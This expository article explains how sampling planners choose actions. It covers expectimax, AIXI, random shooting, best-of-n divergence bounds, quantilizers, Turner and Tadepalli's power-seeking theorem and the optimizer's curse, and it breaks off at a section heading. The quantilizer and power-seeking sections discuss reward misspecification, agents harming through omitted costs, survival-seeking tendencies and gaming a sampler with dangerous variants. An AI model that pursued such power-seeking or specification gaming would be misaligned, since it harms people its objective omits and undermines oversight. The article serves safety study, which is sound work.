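# Planning agents that simulate few futures, and why their behaviour looks erratic

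## Exhaustive planners and planners that sample

A planning agent chooses its actions by first working out what would follow from them. It may be a robot controller, a game-playing program or a purely mathematical model of a decision maker, but it always needs a model of its surroundings that it can run forward. *Warm Starting Neural Dynamics Models From Few Jacobian Samples* (Rochkoulets, De Jonghe and Ishteva, 2026) describes planning in this sense as choosing future actions by simulation, without interacting with the real world.

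Planning agents differ in how much of the future they simulate. An exhaustive planner evaluates every course of action up to some number of steps ahead and computes the exact average result of each. A sampling planner evaluates a random selection of courses of action, estimates their results from random simulations, or does both. An exhaustive planner always makes the same choice in the same situation unless options tie, but a sampling planner may make different choices because they depend on which futures it happened to simulate.

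### States, rewards and policies

At each step the agent performs an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number the agent is built to accumulate. The state describes the environment at one moment, in enough detail that the state and the next action together determine the probabilities of what happens next. Some agents observe the state directly, while others have to rely on the history, the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far.

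The horizon is the number of steps ahead that the planner looks. The textbook chapter *Online Planning* illustrates its importance with an aircraft example. A collision-avoidance planner with a horizon of ten steps advises the pilot to climb or descend only in the last ten seconds before a collision, which is dangerously late. A horizon of 20 steps does better but still misses some cases where an earlier warning would help, and extending the horizon beyond 40 steps brings no further improvement.

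A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every history the agent might meet. Its expected value is the total reward the agent would collect by following it up to the horizon, averaged over all possible futures, weighted by their probabilities.

A fixed action sequence can be worth much less than a policy, because it lists the actions in advance and ignores whatever happens on the way. Suppose a lamp shows red or green with equal probability, and the agent must then open the left or the right door. A prize of 10 lies behind the left door if the lamp is red and behind the right door if it is green. The fixed sequences "wait, then open left" and "wait, then open right" each have an expected value of 5, while the policy "wait, then open the door that matches the lamp" is worth 10. Talvitie (2017), in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, uses the term "blind" for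 policies that depend only on the agent's own past actions, a class that includes fixed sequences. If the environment is deterministic and the agent has a correct model of it, a blind policy can do as well as any other, because the agent can foresee every observation. When outcomes are unpredictable, a plan needs to respond to the state the agent actually reaches, according to the textbook chapter *Sequential Decision Theory*.

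### Expectimax and what it costs

The standard way to find the best policy exactly is the expectimax calculation. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write it for an agent with history $h$ and horizon $m$ roughly as follows:

$$V^m(h)=\max_{a_1}\sum_{x_1}\rho(x_1\mid h a_1)\;\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{x_m}\rho(x_m\mid h a_1x_1\cdots a_m)\,\big[r_1+\cdots+r_m\big]$$

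Here $a_i$ is the action at step $i$, $x_i$ is the percept that follows it (an observation plus a reward $r_i$), and $\rho$ is the model's probability for that percept. The formula is easiest to read backwards from the last step. For each possible history just before that step, the planner finds the action with the highest average reward and records that average as the history's value. It then moves back one step and does the same, using the values it just found. When it reaches the present, it takes the action with the highest value.

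The result is a policy because the formula alternates "max" and "sum". Each maximum after the first is inside a sum over percepts, so the planner can choose a different action for each percept. If all the maxima were moved to the front, the formula would give the value of the best fixed sequence of actions, which in the lamp example is 5 rather than 10.

The expectimax calculation branches over all actions and all percepts at every step, so with $|A|$ actions and $|X|$ percepts there are $(|A|\times|X|)^m$ futures over $m$ steps. Four actions and ten percepts give 1,600 futures at two steps, about 100 million at five and about $10^{16}$ at ten. This still takes far less computation than listing every policy. With two actions, two percepts and six steps, there are 64 fixed action sequences and 4,096 futures, but $2^{63}$ policies (about nine billion billion), because a policy specifies an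 action at each of 63 possible decision points. Expectimax covers all of these policies implicitly because it chooses the action at each decision point separately.

If a problem has few distinct states, the planner can save computation by working out the value of each state once and reusing it. *Online Planning* also describes branch and bound, which discards an action once a bound proves that it cannot beat one already examined. On a standard test problem, in which a car must get up a hill, branch and bound visits about a third as many states as the full search and returns the same answer, though its worst case is no better. Another method samples only $n$ random outcomes per action instead of considering them all. The amount of computation becomes $(n\times|A|)^m$, which no longer depends on the number of states but still grows exponentially with the horizon.

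### AIXI, the exhaustive planner of theory

Expectimax needs a model $\rho$, and so far the agent simply had one. AIXI, a theoretical agent due to Marcus Hutter, does without a given model by planning over a weighted mixture of all computable environments:

$$\xi(x_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n})=\sum_{\rho}2^{-K(\rho)}\,\rho(x_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n})$$

$K(\rho)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes the environment $\rho$, so simpler environments get more weight. As percepts come in, weight shifts to the environments that predicted them better. The agent then plans by expectimax, with $\xi$ in place of $\rho$.

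AIXI is a theoretical ideal that nobody proposes to build. Aslanides's website *AIXIjs* presents AIXI and its variants as attempts to define rational behaviour with minimal assumptions about the environment and no limit on computation. Veness and colleagues likewise treat AIXI as a principle rather than an algorithm. Theory seems to assume exhaustive planning because this separates the question of which action is best from how to find it, and provides a fixed standard for measuring how far a planner that uses less computation falls short. For AIXI, this standard can be stated formally. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that AIXI is by definition the upper bound of the Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones.

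AIXI cannot be run in practice, for two separate reasons. First, expectimax takes too much computation, even if the agent has the true model from the start. Second, the mixture over all computable environments is infinite, and no program can compute it exactly. Even a small class of environments can be too large: Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, considered listing every possible six-by-six grid with two kinds of tile, and found that this gives about $7\times10^{10}$ environments, too many to hold in memory. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) adds that a program can approximate the mixture from below, with estimates that only rise towards the true value, but cannot approximate the AIXI agent in this way. According to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), choosing AIXI's exact action, with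 no tolerance for small errors, may be harder than any problem a program could solve by making guesses that eventually settle on the right answer.

To make a working version, Aslanides and colleagues therefore cut the infinite horizon to a finite one and replace the exact averages with random simulations. Self-AIXI, a variant discussed in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), predicts its own future behaviour instead of searching exhaustively.

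"Exhaustive" describes the search, not the agent's beliefs. AIXI can perform poorly if it starts from a bad set of weights, and in some environments it explores too little to ever find the best behaviour. An exhaustive planner with a wrong model consistently makes the wrong choice.

### The simplest sampling planner

A sampling planner gives up on examining everything. In its plainest form it repeats this cycle before every action:

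1. Draw $K$ action sequences at random, each reaching to the horizon. These are the candidates, and the probabilities with which the planner draws them are its proposal distribution.
2. Simulate each candidate $n$ times from the present state. One simulated future is a rollout, and the total of $K\times n$ rollouts is the simulation budget.
3. Average the total reward over the $n$ rollouts of each candidate.
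4. Pick the candidate with the highest average.
5. Perform the first action of that candidate.
6. Observe the new state, throw the candidates away and begin again at step 1.

Planning again before every action is called replanning. The agent never commits to the rest of the sequence it picked.

Engineers do use planners this simple. Rochkoulets and colleagues use random shooting, which they chose for its simplicity. The planner draws $K$ action sequences uniformly, keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, applies its first action and plans again from the next state. Their environments are deterministic, so one rollout per candidate is enough. *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning* (2017) had used the same method with a learned model. The aim was a controller that needed little enough computation to be practical and could tolerate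 errors in the model.

The simulated driving agent in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) compares only 15 action sequences, each 15 or 25 steps long depending on the version of the agent. It performs the first four actions of the best sequence, then plans again. The 15 sequences include ready-made manoeuvres, such as driving straight or braking, and random two-part combinations of these. Including ready-made manoeuvres makes sense because actions drawn at random often do not add up to meaningful behaviour, according to *Deep Dynamics Models for Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2019). The paper also points out that uniform random shooting works poorly with long horizons and with many action dimensions, as in a robot hand with many joints.

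The planner that Talvitie analyses instead runs $N$ rollouts for each possible first action. A fixed rule, the rollout policy, chooses the later actions in each rollout, often at random. The planner then takes the action whose rollouts had the highest average return. Tree search, a more elaborate related method, uses the results of early rollouts to decide which actions to try in later ones.

### Coverage error and estimation error

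A sampling planner can make two kinds of error that an exhaustive one cannot. It may never simulate the best action sequence, which is a coverage error. It may also make an estimation error, in which the random outcomes of its rollouts cause it to misestimate an option's value and rank a worse option above a better one.

For a planner that chooses among fixed sequences, the two add up exactly. Let $V(c)$ be the true expected value of a sequence $c$, $V^*$ the value of the best sequence there is, $C$ the set of candidates and $\hat c$ the candidate that the planner picks. Then

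$$V^*-V(\hat c)=\underbrace{\Big[V^*-\max_{c\in C}V(c)\Big]}_{\text{coverage}}+\underbrace{\Big[\max_{c\in C}V(c)-V(\hat c)\Big]}_{\text{estimation}}$$

Suppose that the best possible sequence is worth 100, the best candidate 70 and the chosen candidate 60. The agent then loses 30 to coverage error and 10 to estimation error. With a fixed simulation budget, it has to trade one kind of error against the other. It can use a hundred rollouts to test a hundred candidates once each, which makes coverage errors rarer, or to test ten candidates ten times each, which makes estimation errors rarer.

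People who use simulation to design warehouses or assembly lines face the same two problems. In *A Brief Introduction to Optimization via Simulation*, Hong and Nelson (2009) observe that there are often so many possible designs that a search can evaluate only a small proportion of them. They also warn that the search may miss the best of the designs it simulated, because it tends to select designs that happened to receive favourable samples.

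Some planners are prone to only one of the two errors. Random shooting in a deterministic environment makes no estimation errors if its model is correct, because a single rollout gives a candidate's exact value. Talvitie's planner tries every first action, so it cannot overlook one, but its averages are noisy. If its rollout policy is poor, a good first action also looks bad because bad actions follow it in the simulations. This problem fits neither category, and more rollouts do not fix it. A short horizon and a faulty model also cause mistakes that are not due to sampling, and both affect exhaustive planners too.

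The equation measures the loss from carrying out the whole sequence, but a replanning agent performs only the first action of each plan. It may miss the best sequence and still take the right first step if the candidate it picked begins with the same action.

### The corridor

An invented example makes the effects of sampling easy to calculate. An agent stands at the start of a corridor six steps long. At each step it can either advance or collect a small reward, but collecting sends it back to the start. Advancing six times in a row takes it to the end of the corridor, where it earns a large prize worth more than six small rewards. There are $2^6=64$ possible sequences of six actions, and only one of them earns the prize.

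The agent is a sampling planner with a correct model of the corridor. Before each action it draws $K$ candidate action sequences uniformly and with replacement, each covering the remaining steps to the end of the corridor. If at least one candidate wins the prize, the agent advances; otherwise it collects the small reward and returns to the start. It keeps nothing from one round of planning to the next, not even a winning sequence.

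The rule for when no candidate wins is a simplification. A real random-shooting planner would rank the losing candidates by their small rewards, and might advance because the best of them happened to begin with an advance. The corridor agent never advances for that reason. The corridor is also deterministic, so one rollout gives a candidate's exact value, and every mistake the agent makes there is a coverage error.

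## Which action sequences get simulated

The corridor agent needs luck to find the prize, and it is easy to compute how much. Let $n$ be the number of candidates it draws (the $K$ of the planning cycle above). Suppose the proposal distribution produces a certain action sequence with probability $p$. One draw misses it with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent draws all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. The planner therefore simulates the sequence at least once with probability

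$$1-(1-p)^n$$

In the corridor $p$ is 1/64. Ten candidates include the winning sequence about 15% of the time, 44 candidates about 50%, 100 about 79% and 200 about 96%. Even 64 candidates, the number of possible sequences, include it less than two thirds of the time, because random draws repeat some sequences and miss others. If a planner never drew the same sequence twice, its $n$ candidates would include the winning one with probability $n/64$. This is only slightly better than random drawing for ten candidates, but it guarantees success at 64. Some tree-search programs use Gumbel sampling to avoid repeats among the first actions they examine.

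Solving the formula for $n$ shows that reducing the chance of a miss to $\delta$ takes $\ln\delta/\ln(1-p)$ candidates. The corridor agent needs 293 candidates for a 99% chance of finding the prize. For small $p$, an even chance takes about $0.69/p$ candidates. Each extra step of corridor halves $p$ and so doubles this number, which reaches about 727,000 at 20 steps.

### Outcomes with many routes

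A planner can only pick a plan it has simulated. If it simulates $n$ plans drawn independently from a proposal distribution, and each draw produces a given plan with probability $p$, it picks that plan with probability at most $1-(1-p)^n$, which is never more than $np$. This limit holds however good the plan is. For example, if the proposal distribution produces a plan once in a million draws, an agent with ten candidates chooses it at most once in 100,000 decisions on average, even if the plan is worth a thousand times more than the alternatives.

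For an outcome that several sequences lead to, $p$ is their combined probability. Suppose the corridor has a side door that opens if the agent collects twice at the very beginning, with a prize of 60 behind it, and the prize at the far end is worth 100. One sequence in 64 wins the 100, and 16 in 64 win the 60. If the planner picks the best of its candidates, its first choice of plan comes out as follows:

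| Candidates | Plan for the 100 | Plan for the 60 | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 25% | 73% |
| 10 | 15% | 81% | 5% |
| 44 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 100 | 79% | 21% | 0% |
| 200 | 96% | 4% | 0% |

An exhaustive planner always chooses the 100. The planner with ten candidates prefers 100 to 60 just as strongly, but four times out of five it plans for the 60 because none of its candidates reaches the 100. Planners with few samples therefore tend to choose good outcomes that many sequences reach over better ones that only one sequence reaches.

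### How far the best of n moves from the proposals

A planner with one candidate behaves like its proposal distribution. As $n$ grows, its choices move away from that distribution and towards the best sequence, so $n$ limits how strongly the agent optimises. Language model researchers have measured this shift in best-of-n sampling, which is the same procedure. They draw $n$ answers from a model and keep the one that a reward function scores highest.

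Their usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If $\pi(c)$ is the probability of proposing plan $c$ and $\pi_n(c)$ the probability of choosing it as the best of $n$, the divergence is

$$D(\pi_n\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_c \pi_n(c)\,\ln\frac{\pi_n(c)}{\pi(c)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the agent's choices from its proposals, measured in nats, is zero when the two distributions agree. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that it never exceeds $\ln n-(n-1)/n$ when the agent picks the best of $n$ proposals. The bound is about 1.4 nats for $n=10$, 3.6 for $n=100$ and 5.9 for $n=1000$. For comparison, an agent that ruled out the worst three quarters of its proposals and chose at random from the rest would also have a divergence of about 1.4 nats.

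Several earlier papers had treated the formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues show with a small example how wrong that can be. If there are only two possible answers, equally likely, the divergence can never exceed $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when each answer is so improbable that $n$ draws rarely repeat one. It is far off for the corridor. If all losing sequences count as ties and the planner picks among them at random, ten candidates produce a divergence of only 0.2 nats, because most of the time all ten tie. No number of candidates can produce more than $\ln 64$, about 4.2 nats, which is the exhaustive planner's divergence.

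*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) bounds a family of related measures, the Rényi divergences. The measure at one end of the family depends only on the plan whose probability has grown by the largest factor, and its bound is $\ln n$. This restates the $np$ limit in logarithms, because taking the best of $n$ can multiply a plan's probability by at most $n$.

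The early candidates bring most of the improvement. According to Beirami and colleagues, the best of $n$ candidates beats one new proposal at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, because each of the $n+1$ draws is equally likely to be the best. That limit is 91% for ten candidates and 99% for a hundred. How much better the winner is, however, depends on the problem. In the corridor, nearly all the value lies in one sequence, so going from ten candidates to a hundred makes a great difference.

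### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, an agent that deliberately limits its optimisation. She was concerned that a utility function might leave out something its designers care about. For example, a maximiser told to make money on the stock market might crash the market if doing so were profitable. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as actions weighted by how likely a human is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected utility and chooses at random from the top fraction $q$.

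No action can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Let $c(a)\ge 0$ be the harm that action $a$ does and the utility function omits, $\gamma$ the base distribution and $Q$ the quantilizer's choice probabilities. Then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a)$$

According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor showed that an agent that picks from the top 10% of a base distribution does at most ten times that distribution's expected harm, and one that picks from the top 1% does at most a hundred times. This holds even if nobody knows what the harm is. Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal among strategies that limit expected harm in this way.

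The same derivation works for a sampling planner, with $n$ in place of $1/q$. A planner that takes the best of ten proposals does at most ten times the expected harm of a random proposal, the same guarantee as a 0.1-quantilizer. However, its choice ranks lower on average, at the 91st percentile of proposals rather than the quantilizer's 95th, and falls outside the top tenth 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$). In the comments on the LessWrong post *Explained Simply Quantilizers*, one reader still recommends taking the best of $N$ samples, as simpler and almost as good.

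The guarantee is weak if harmful actions are common in the base distribution, because ten times the base harm is then a great deal. A uniform distribution over action sequences has no particular tendency to be safe. Another reader of *Explained Simply Quantilizers* asked whether a very capable system could fill the top tenth with thousands of trivial variants of one dangerous action. The reply was that the system only picks from samples of a distribution that people already trust, and doesn't write the list itself. That seems right as long as the base distribution is separate from the optimiser, which is no longer true if a planner adapts its own proposals.

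Some critics of satisficing, Herbert Simon's idea of settling for any option that is good enough, object that a satisficer might build a maximiser because that is a very effective way to reach its threshold. MIRI replies that a quantilizer would rarely do so if building a maximiser is very unlikely under its base distribution, but concedes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If each of $T$ successive choices can multiply a probability by $n$, the whole series can multiply it by $n^T$, which is a million for ten candidates and six steps. A planner that replans before every action has this problem too, so the $np$ limit on the plan it picks in one round gives little assurance about the path it ends up taking. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* partly addresses this by quantilizing over whole policies in problems with finitely many states, and models the unknown harm as a penalty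 at each step.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization For Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when quantilization gives the best available guarantee. It does so if the part of performance that the stated reward omits can be much worse than expected but has an upper limit. If the possible loss is limited instead, either imitating the base distribution or maximising fully guarantees more. If neither the loss nor the gain is limited, only imitation guarantees anything.

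Carey also tested quantilizers on three games with misleading rewards. One rewarded a simulated one-legged robot for leaning forward, when the real aim was to keep hopping along. Agents trained to maximise the misleading reward did badly by the true measure in all three games, and quantilizers did better. A 0.01-quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those was a pinball game, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. The tests are therefore stronger evidence against maximising a faulty reward than for quantilizers in particular.

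People also disagree about whether anyone can build a quantilizer. A commenter on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, calls training one an open problem, while a commenter on *Explained Simply Quantilizers* thinks it should be easy with a language model, though the result would probably perform too poorly to be useful.

### Drawing until something is good enough

A planner need not fix the number of candidates in advance. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, describe an agent that draws one option at a time from a distribution $Q$, its prior knowledge about which options are good, and decides on the spot whether to take it. It accepts option $x$ with probability

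$$e^{\alpha\,(U(x)-U^*)}$$

where $U(x)$ is the option's utility, $U^*$ is the highest utility attainable and $\alpha$ says how demanding the agent is. If it rejects the option, it draws again. Statisticians know the procedure as rejection sampling. At $\alpha=0$ the agent takes the first thing it draws, and as $\alpha$ grows it holds out for the best. Its choices follow the distribution $P(x)\propto Q(x)\,e^{\alpha U(x)}$, which also gives the best trade-off between expected utility and KL divergence from $Q$. With a uniform $Q$ this is the Boltzmann model of an imperfect agent, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value.

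Suppose the winning sequence in the corridor has utility 1 and every other sequence has utility 0. With $\alpha=3$, the agent draws about 15 sequences on average before it accepts one, and it accepts the winner 24% of the time. With $\alpha=5$, it draws about 45 and accepts the winner 70% of the time. A planner that always draws 45 sequences finds the winner 51% of the time. The rejection sampler makes better use of its draws because it stops as soon as it draws the winner and usually continues otherwise.

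If each draw is accepted with probability $p_\alpha$, limiting the risk of failure to $\delta$ takes $\ln\delta/\ln(1-p_\alpha)$ draws. This is the coverage formula solved for $n$, with acceptance in place of one particular sequence. Ortega and colleagues stress that the effort does not depend on the number of options. In their simulation, the agent chose one of a million policies after inspecting a small number that depended on $\alpha$.

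This does not help the agent in long corridors, because the effort stays constant only if the proportion of good options does. Letting the agent take each step with either foot first would add many sequences without changing the share that win, but adding a seventh step to the corridor halves that share. The method also assumes that the agent knows $U^*$, and finding it seems to require the search that the method is meant to avoid. An upper limit on utility is enough to give the correct choice probabilities, but setting it too high by $\Delta$ multiplies the number of draws by $e^{\alpha\Delta}$. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that their approach had not won wide acceptance after about a decade of research, and they attribute this partly to disagreement over what its quantities mean.

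### What the best of k shares with full maximisers

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that an agent that looks at only a few options can still have the habits of full maximisers, such as staying alive and keeping options open. One of the many kinds of agent they consider draws $k$ outcomes uniformly at random and takes the best.

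One example is a simplified Pac-Man game. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can get a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign three different utilities, such as 10, 5 and 0, to death, the cherry and the apple. A utility maximiser chooses a fruit in four of the six and death in the other two, because two of the three outcomes involve surviving.

An agent that takes the best of two random draws, with repeats allowed, gets the outcome it ranks first with probability 5/9, the second with probability 3/9 and the third with probability 1/9. It therefore survives 44% of the time when it ranks death first, 67% when it ranks death second and 89% when it ranks death last. Survival is more likely than death in four of the six possible rankings, the same proportion as for the maximiser, although this agent behaves less consistently.

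The general result compares a set of outcomes $A$ with a larger set $B$ that contains $m$ copies of $A$, meaning that relabelling outcomes turns $A$ into different parts of $B$. Among all the ways of reassigning any utility function's values to the outcomes, at least $m$ times as many make the agent likelier to end up in $B$ than in $A$ as make it likelier to end up in $A$. The result holds for every $k$, and also for maximisers, Boltzmann agents, satisficers, quantilizers with a uniform base distribution, and even agents that minimise utility. The tendency evidently comes from the number of outcomes in each set and doesn't require the agent to choose well.

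The condition that draws are uniform over outcomes matters a great deal for planners that sample action sequences. Turner and Tadepalli note that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a randomly chosen destination. Suppose 90% of random move sequences end with the ghost killing Pac-Man and 5% end at each fruit. Two draws then both end in death 81% of the time, so the agent probably dies under each of the six assignments of utility. A planner that samples few candidates shares the maximiser's preference for keeping options open only if those candidates reach the states where the options exist.

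Turner and Tadepalli describe a similar effect in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game with many rooms and rare rewards. An early deep learning agent explored too poorly to get out of the first room, so no choice of reward could make it leave. They expect algorithms that explore better to show the tendency more strongly. They also point out that their theorem does not prove that anyone will build AI systems that seek power. It counts possible goals without accounting for how likely designers are to give an agent each one.

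### Better proposals

A planner can raise $p$ instead of $n$. If the corridor agent's proposals advanced with probability 0.8 at each step rather than 0.5, the winning sequence would come up in 26% of draws, and a set of ten candidates would include it 95% of the time.

The cross-entropy method searches for such a distribution during planning itself:

1. Start with a broad proposal distribution, such as an even chance of each action at every step.
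2. Draw a batch of candidates and simulate them.
3. Keep the best few, perhaps the top tenth.
4. Set the probability of each action at each step to its frequency among the candidates kept. For continuous actions, such as the force on a robot's joint, use their average and spread.
5. Repeat for several rounds, then perform the first action of the best sequence found or of the final average.

Random shooting stops after step 2 and takes the best candidate. The extra rounds help only when sequences that nearly succeed score better than the rest.

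In an easier corridor, each advance earns a small reward and collecting earns nothing. The ten best of 100 random candidates will typically be one or two that advance all six times and eight or nine that advance five times. Together, these ten advance on about 86% of their steps. If new candidates are drawn with that frequency, the chance that one advances all six times rises from 1.6% to about 40%. In an easier corridor of 20 steps, a rough calculation suggests that three or four rounds of 100 candidates would usually reach the end, while uniform drawing needs about 727,000 candidates for an even chance.

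In the original corridor, which rewards collecting, the method makes matters worse. If none of the first 100 candidates wins, the ten best are those that collected most often. They advance at only about 14% of their steps, and the chance that a new draw wins falls from one in 64 to roughly one in 130,000. Even if one of the 100 wins, the other nine that the planner keeps still pull the distribution towards collecting, so the planner will probably lose the winning sequence unless it stores it separately. Keeping only the best candidate would avoid this, but then one lucky find would determine everything the planner simulates next.

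A planner can also start with good proposals, either from a network trained on earlier searches or human demonstrations, or from a list that its designers wrote. The simulated driving agent of 2026 relies on ready-made manoeuvres because, if a suitable one is on the list, $p$ is 1 and a single candidate is enough. Carey notes that Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch independently arrived at a form of quantilization in 2017, while working on planning with learned models. Quantilization makes sense there because a planner that searches widely in an imperfect model will find sequences that look excellent only because the model is wrong about them, and staying close to familiar behaviour limits how often it picks one.

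However, the planner rarely simulates sequences that its proposals make unlikely. If the corridor agent had learned its proposals in a place where collecting was usually right, and so advanced with probability 0.2 at each step, it would draw the winning sequence once in 15,625 draws on average. It would then need nearly 11,000 candidates for an even chance of finding the prize. If a sequence has probability zero, the agent never draws it, however many candidates it simulates, and it can't detect the omission because it compares its candidates only with each other. Designers can reduce the problem by drawing a tenth of the candidates uniformly, so that no sequence needs more than about ten times as many draws as it would under uniform sampling.

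A biased proposal makes a planner miss bad plans as well as good ones, including forbidden plans that a larger search would find. A planner that imitates people will seldom simulate a brilliant or disastrous shortcut that nobody takes. If a harmful but high-scoring sequence comes up once in 10,000 draws, a planner that draws ten candidates will simulate it in about one decision in a thousand, while one that draws 10,000 will simulate it in 63% of decisions.

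## How noisy simulations misrank options, and how many are worth running

A planner may reject the best option even after simulating it, because the average of a few random rollouts can be well above or below an option's true value. Such estimation errors can't occur in the deterministic corridor, but few real environments are so predictable.

### The chance of choosing the worse option

Suppose a planner compares two options whose true expected values differ by $D$. It runs $n$ independent rollouts of each and picks the option with the higher average reward. Each rollout's reward varies around its option's true expected value with standard deviation $s$.

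An average of $n$ rollouts has variance $s^2/n$, so the difference between two independent averages has variance $2s^2/n$ and standard deviation $s\sqrt{2/n}$. This difference is $D$ on average. It follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) exactly if single rewards do, and approximately if $n$ is large. The planner errs when the difference comes out negative, which happens with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{D\sqrt n}{s\sqrt 2}\right)$$

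where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below $x$. For $D=0.2$ and $s=1$, the planner picks the worse option about 44% of the time with one rollout per option, 33% with ten and 8% with a hundred. To get the error rate down to 5% it needs about $5.4\,s^2/D^2$ rollouts per option, which is 136 here. If the options were only half as far apart, it would need four times as many.

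Close calls cause most of the errors, and they are also the cases where an error costs least. The average loss from misranking is $D$ times the chance of picking the worse option. With ten rollouts per option and $s=1$, it looks like this:

| True difference $D$ | Chance of picking the worse option | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 46% | 0.023 |
| 0.2 | 33% | 0.065 |
| 0.34 | 22% | 0.076 |
| 0.5 | 13% | 0.066 |
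| 1 | 1% | 0.013 |

When the options differ by 0.05, the planner chooses almost no better than a coin toss, but the average loss is small. When they differ by 1, it almost never chooses wrongly. The average loss is largest at a difference of about 0.34, where it is still only 0.076. With $n$ rollouts, the largest average loss is about $0.24\,s/\sqrt n$. Someone who counts the planner's wrong choices but ignores how much value each one loses will think the planner is much worse than it is.

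These figures depend on the bell curve, which is a poor approximation if most of an option's value comes from rare events. Suppose one option pays 100 once in a hundred times and otherwise nothing, averaging 1, while the other always pays 0.5. With ten rollouts, the planner picks the worse option 90% of the time, because that is how often none of the rollouts includes the payout of 100. The formula, adapted to one noisy and one certain option, puts the chance of error at only 44%. Rare disasters can also be missing from every rollout.

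### The optimizer's curse

Noise also tends to make the winning option look better than it is. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that a decision maker who always picks the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if each estimate is correct on average. The winner tends to be an option that was lucky in the simulations, so its real result tends to fall short of its estimate.

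Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $\tilde V(c)$ be the estimate for option $c$ and $V(c)$ its true value. If $\hat c$ is the option with the highest estimate and $c^*$ the truly best one, then

$$\tilde V(\hat c)-V(\hat c)\;\ge\;\tilde V(\hat c)-V(c^*)\;\ge\;\tilde V(c^*)-V(c^*)$$

The first inequality holds because no option is truly better than $c^*$, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than $\hat c$. The right-hand side is zero on average because the estimate for any fixed option is unbiased. The left-hand side, the amount by which the planner overrates its choice, is therefore at least zero on average.

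The overestimate of the winning option grows with the number of options, but more and more slowly. Smith and Winkler calculated it for equally good options with independent, normally distributed errors. On average, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.56 standard deviations of the estimates with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. If a single rollout's result has standard deviation $s$, a planner that gives each of ten options ten rollouts has estimates with a standard deviation of $s/\sqrt{10}$, or $0.32\,s$. It overestimates its winner by $1.54\times0.32\,s$, or about $0.49\,s$, on average. A hundred rollouts per option would reduce this to $0.15\,s$.

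A planner overrates its choice most when all the options are equally good. If one option is clearly better, it usually wins without a lucky estimate. Smith and Winkler tested three options with equal gaps between their true values. A programming error made the effect look too small, and *Correction to: “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (2007) gives new figures. With gaps of one standard deviation of the estimates, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time and overrates its choice by 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22 as first published. With gaps of two standard deviations, the figures are 92% and 0.21.

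The curse leads to worse choices when the planner compares the winner with something whose value it knows more exactly. It does not worsen the choice among options that the planner has tested equally well and has no other information about. Suppose that ten risky options are all worth 0, with $s=1$, and that the agent can instead take a certain reward of 0.3. If it tests one risky option with ten rollouts, it wrongly prefers that option to the certain reward 17% of the time. If it tests all ten this way and compares the best-looking one with the certain reward, it wrongly gives up the certain reward 85% of the time.

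Uneven testing has a similar effect. When many options compete, the planner favours the ones it has tested least. If it gives nine of ten equally good options a hundred rollouts each and the tenth only one, it picks the tenth about 44% of the time instead of 10%, because a single rollout varies much more than an average of a hundred.

In his blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman considers decision trees in which chance first determines the situation and the decision maker then picks the best option. Adding up the estimates of the winning options overrates the whole tree. Expectimax has this structure, so a planner that uses noisy estimates adds some inflation at every maximum, and averaging over chance events does not remove it. If a state offers ten worthless options and the planner gives each ten rollouts, the state appears to be worth $0.49\,s$ on average,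 where $s$ is the standard deviation of a single rollout, while a state with one worthless option appears to be worth nothing. The planner will therefore favour states with many choices even when none of the choices is any good.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat the estimates with suspicion and combine them with prior expectations. If the true values of options usually vary around a mean $\mu$ with standard deviation $\tau$, the best guess at an option's value after $n$ rollouts is

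$$\mu+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2/n}\,\big(\tilde V-\mu\big)$$

if both the values and the errors are normally distributed. With $\mu=0$, $\tau=0.3$, $s=1$ and ten rollouts, an estimate of 0.49 shrinks to 0.23, and the agent in the example takes the certain 0.3. When all options have had the same number of rollouts and the same prior, shrinking changes none of their ranks, but an option with a single rollout loses most of its apparent lead. Ben-Haim's objection is that somebody has to supply the prior probabilities. A planner that has made many similar decisions could estimate them from its own records, but one in an unfamiliar environment would have to guess.

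### Testing every option against the same luck

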